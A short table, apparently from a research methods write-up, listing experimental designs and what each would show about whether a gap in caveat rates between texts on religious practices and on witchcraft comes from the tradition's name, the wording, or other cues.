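| Many words, adjusted for ratings | The measured differences in frequency, register and favourability don't account for the whole gap, in the range where the two groups overlap. |
| The same nouns with both traditions | Naming a different tradition changes the caveat rate when the noun stays the same. |
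| Two cues changed separately, in all four combinations | Each cue has a stated effect at each value of the other, and the interaction has a stated size. |
| Practices described without their names | The gap doesn't depend on the words "prayer" and "spell". |
| An invented practice with two framings | Calling an unfamiliar practice witchcraft instead of religion raises the caveat rate. |
| Any of these with graded positive controls, and no gap found | A gap as large as the smallest one the controls reliably detected is unlikely. |
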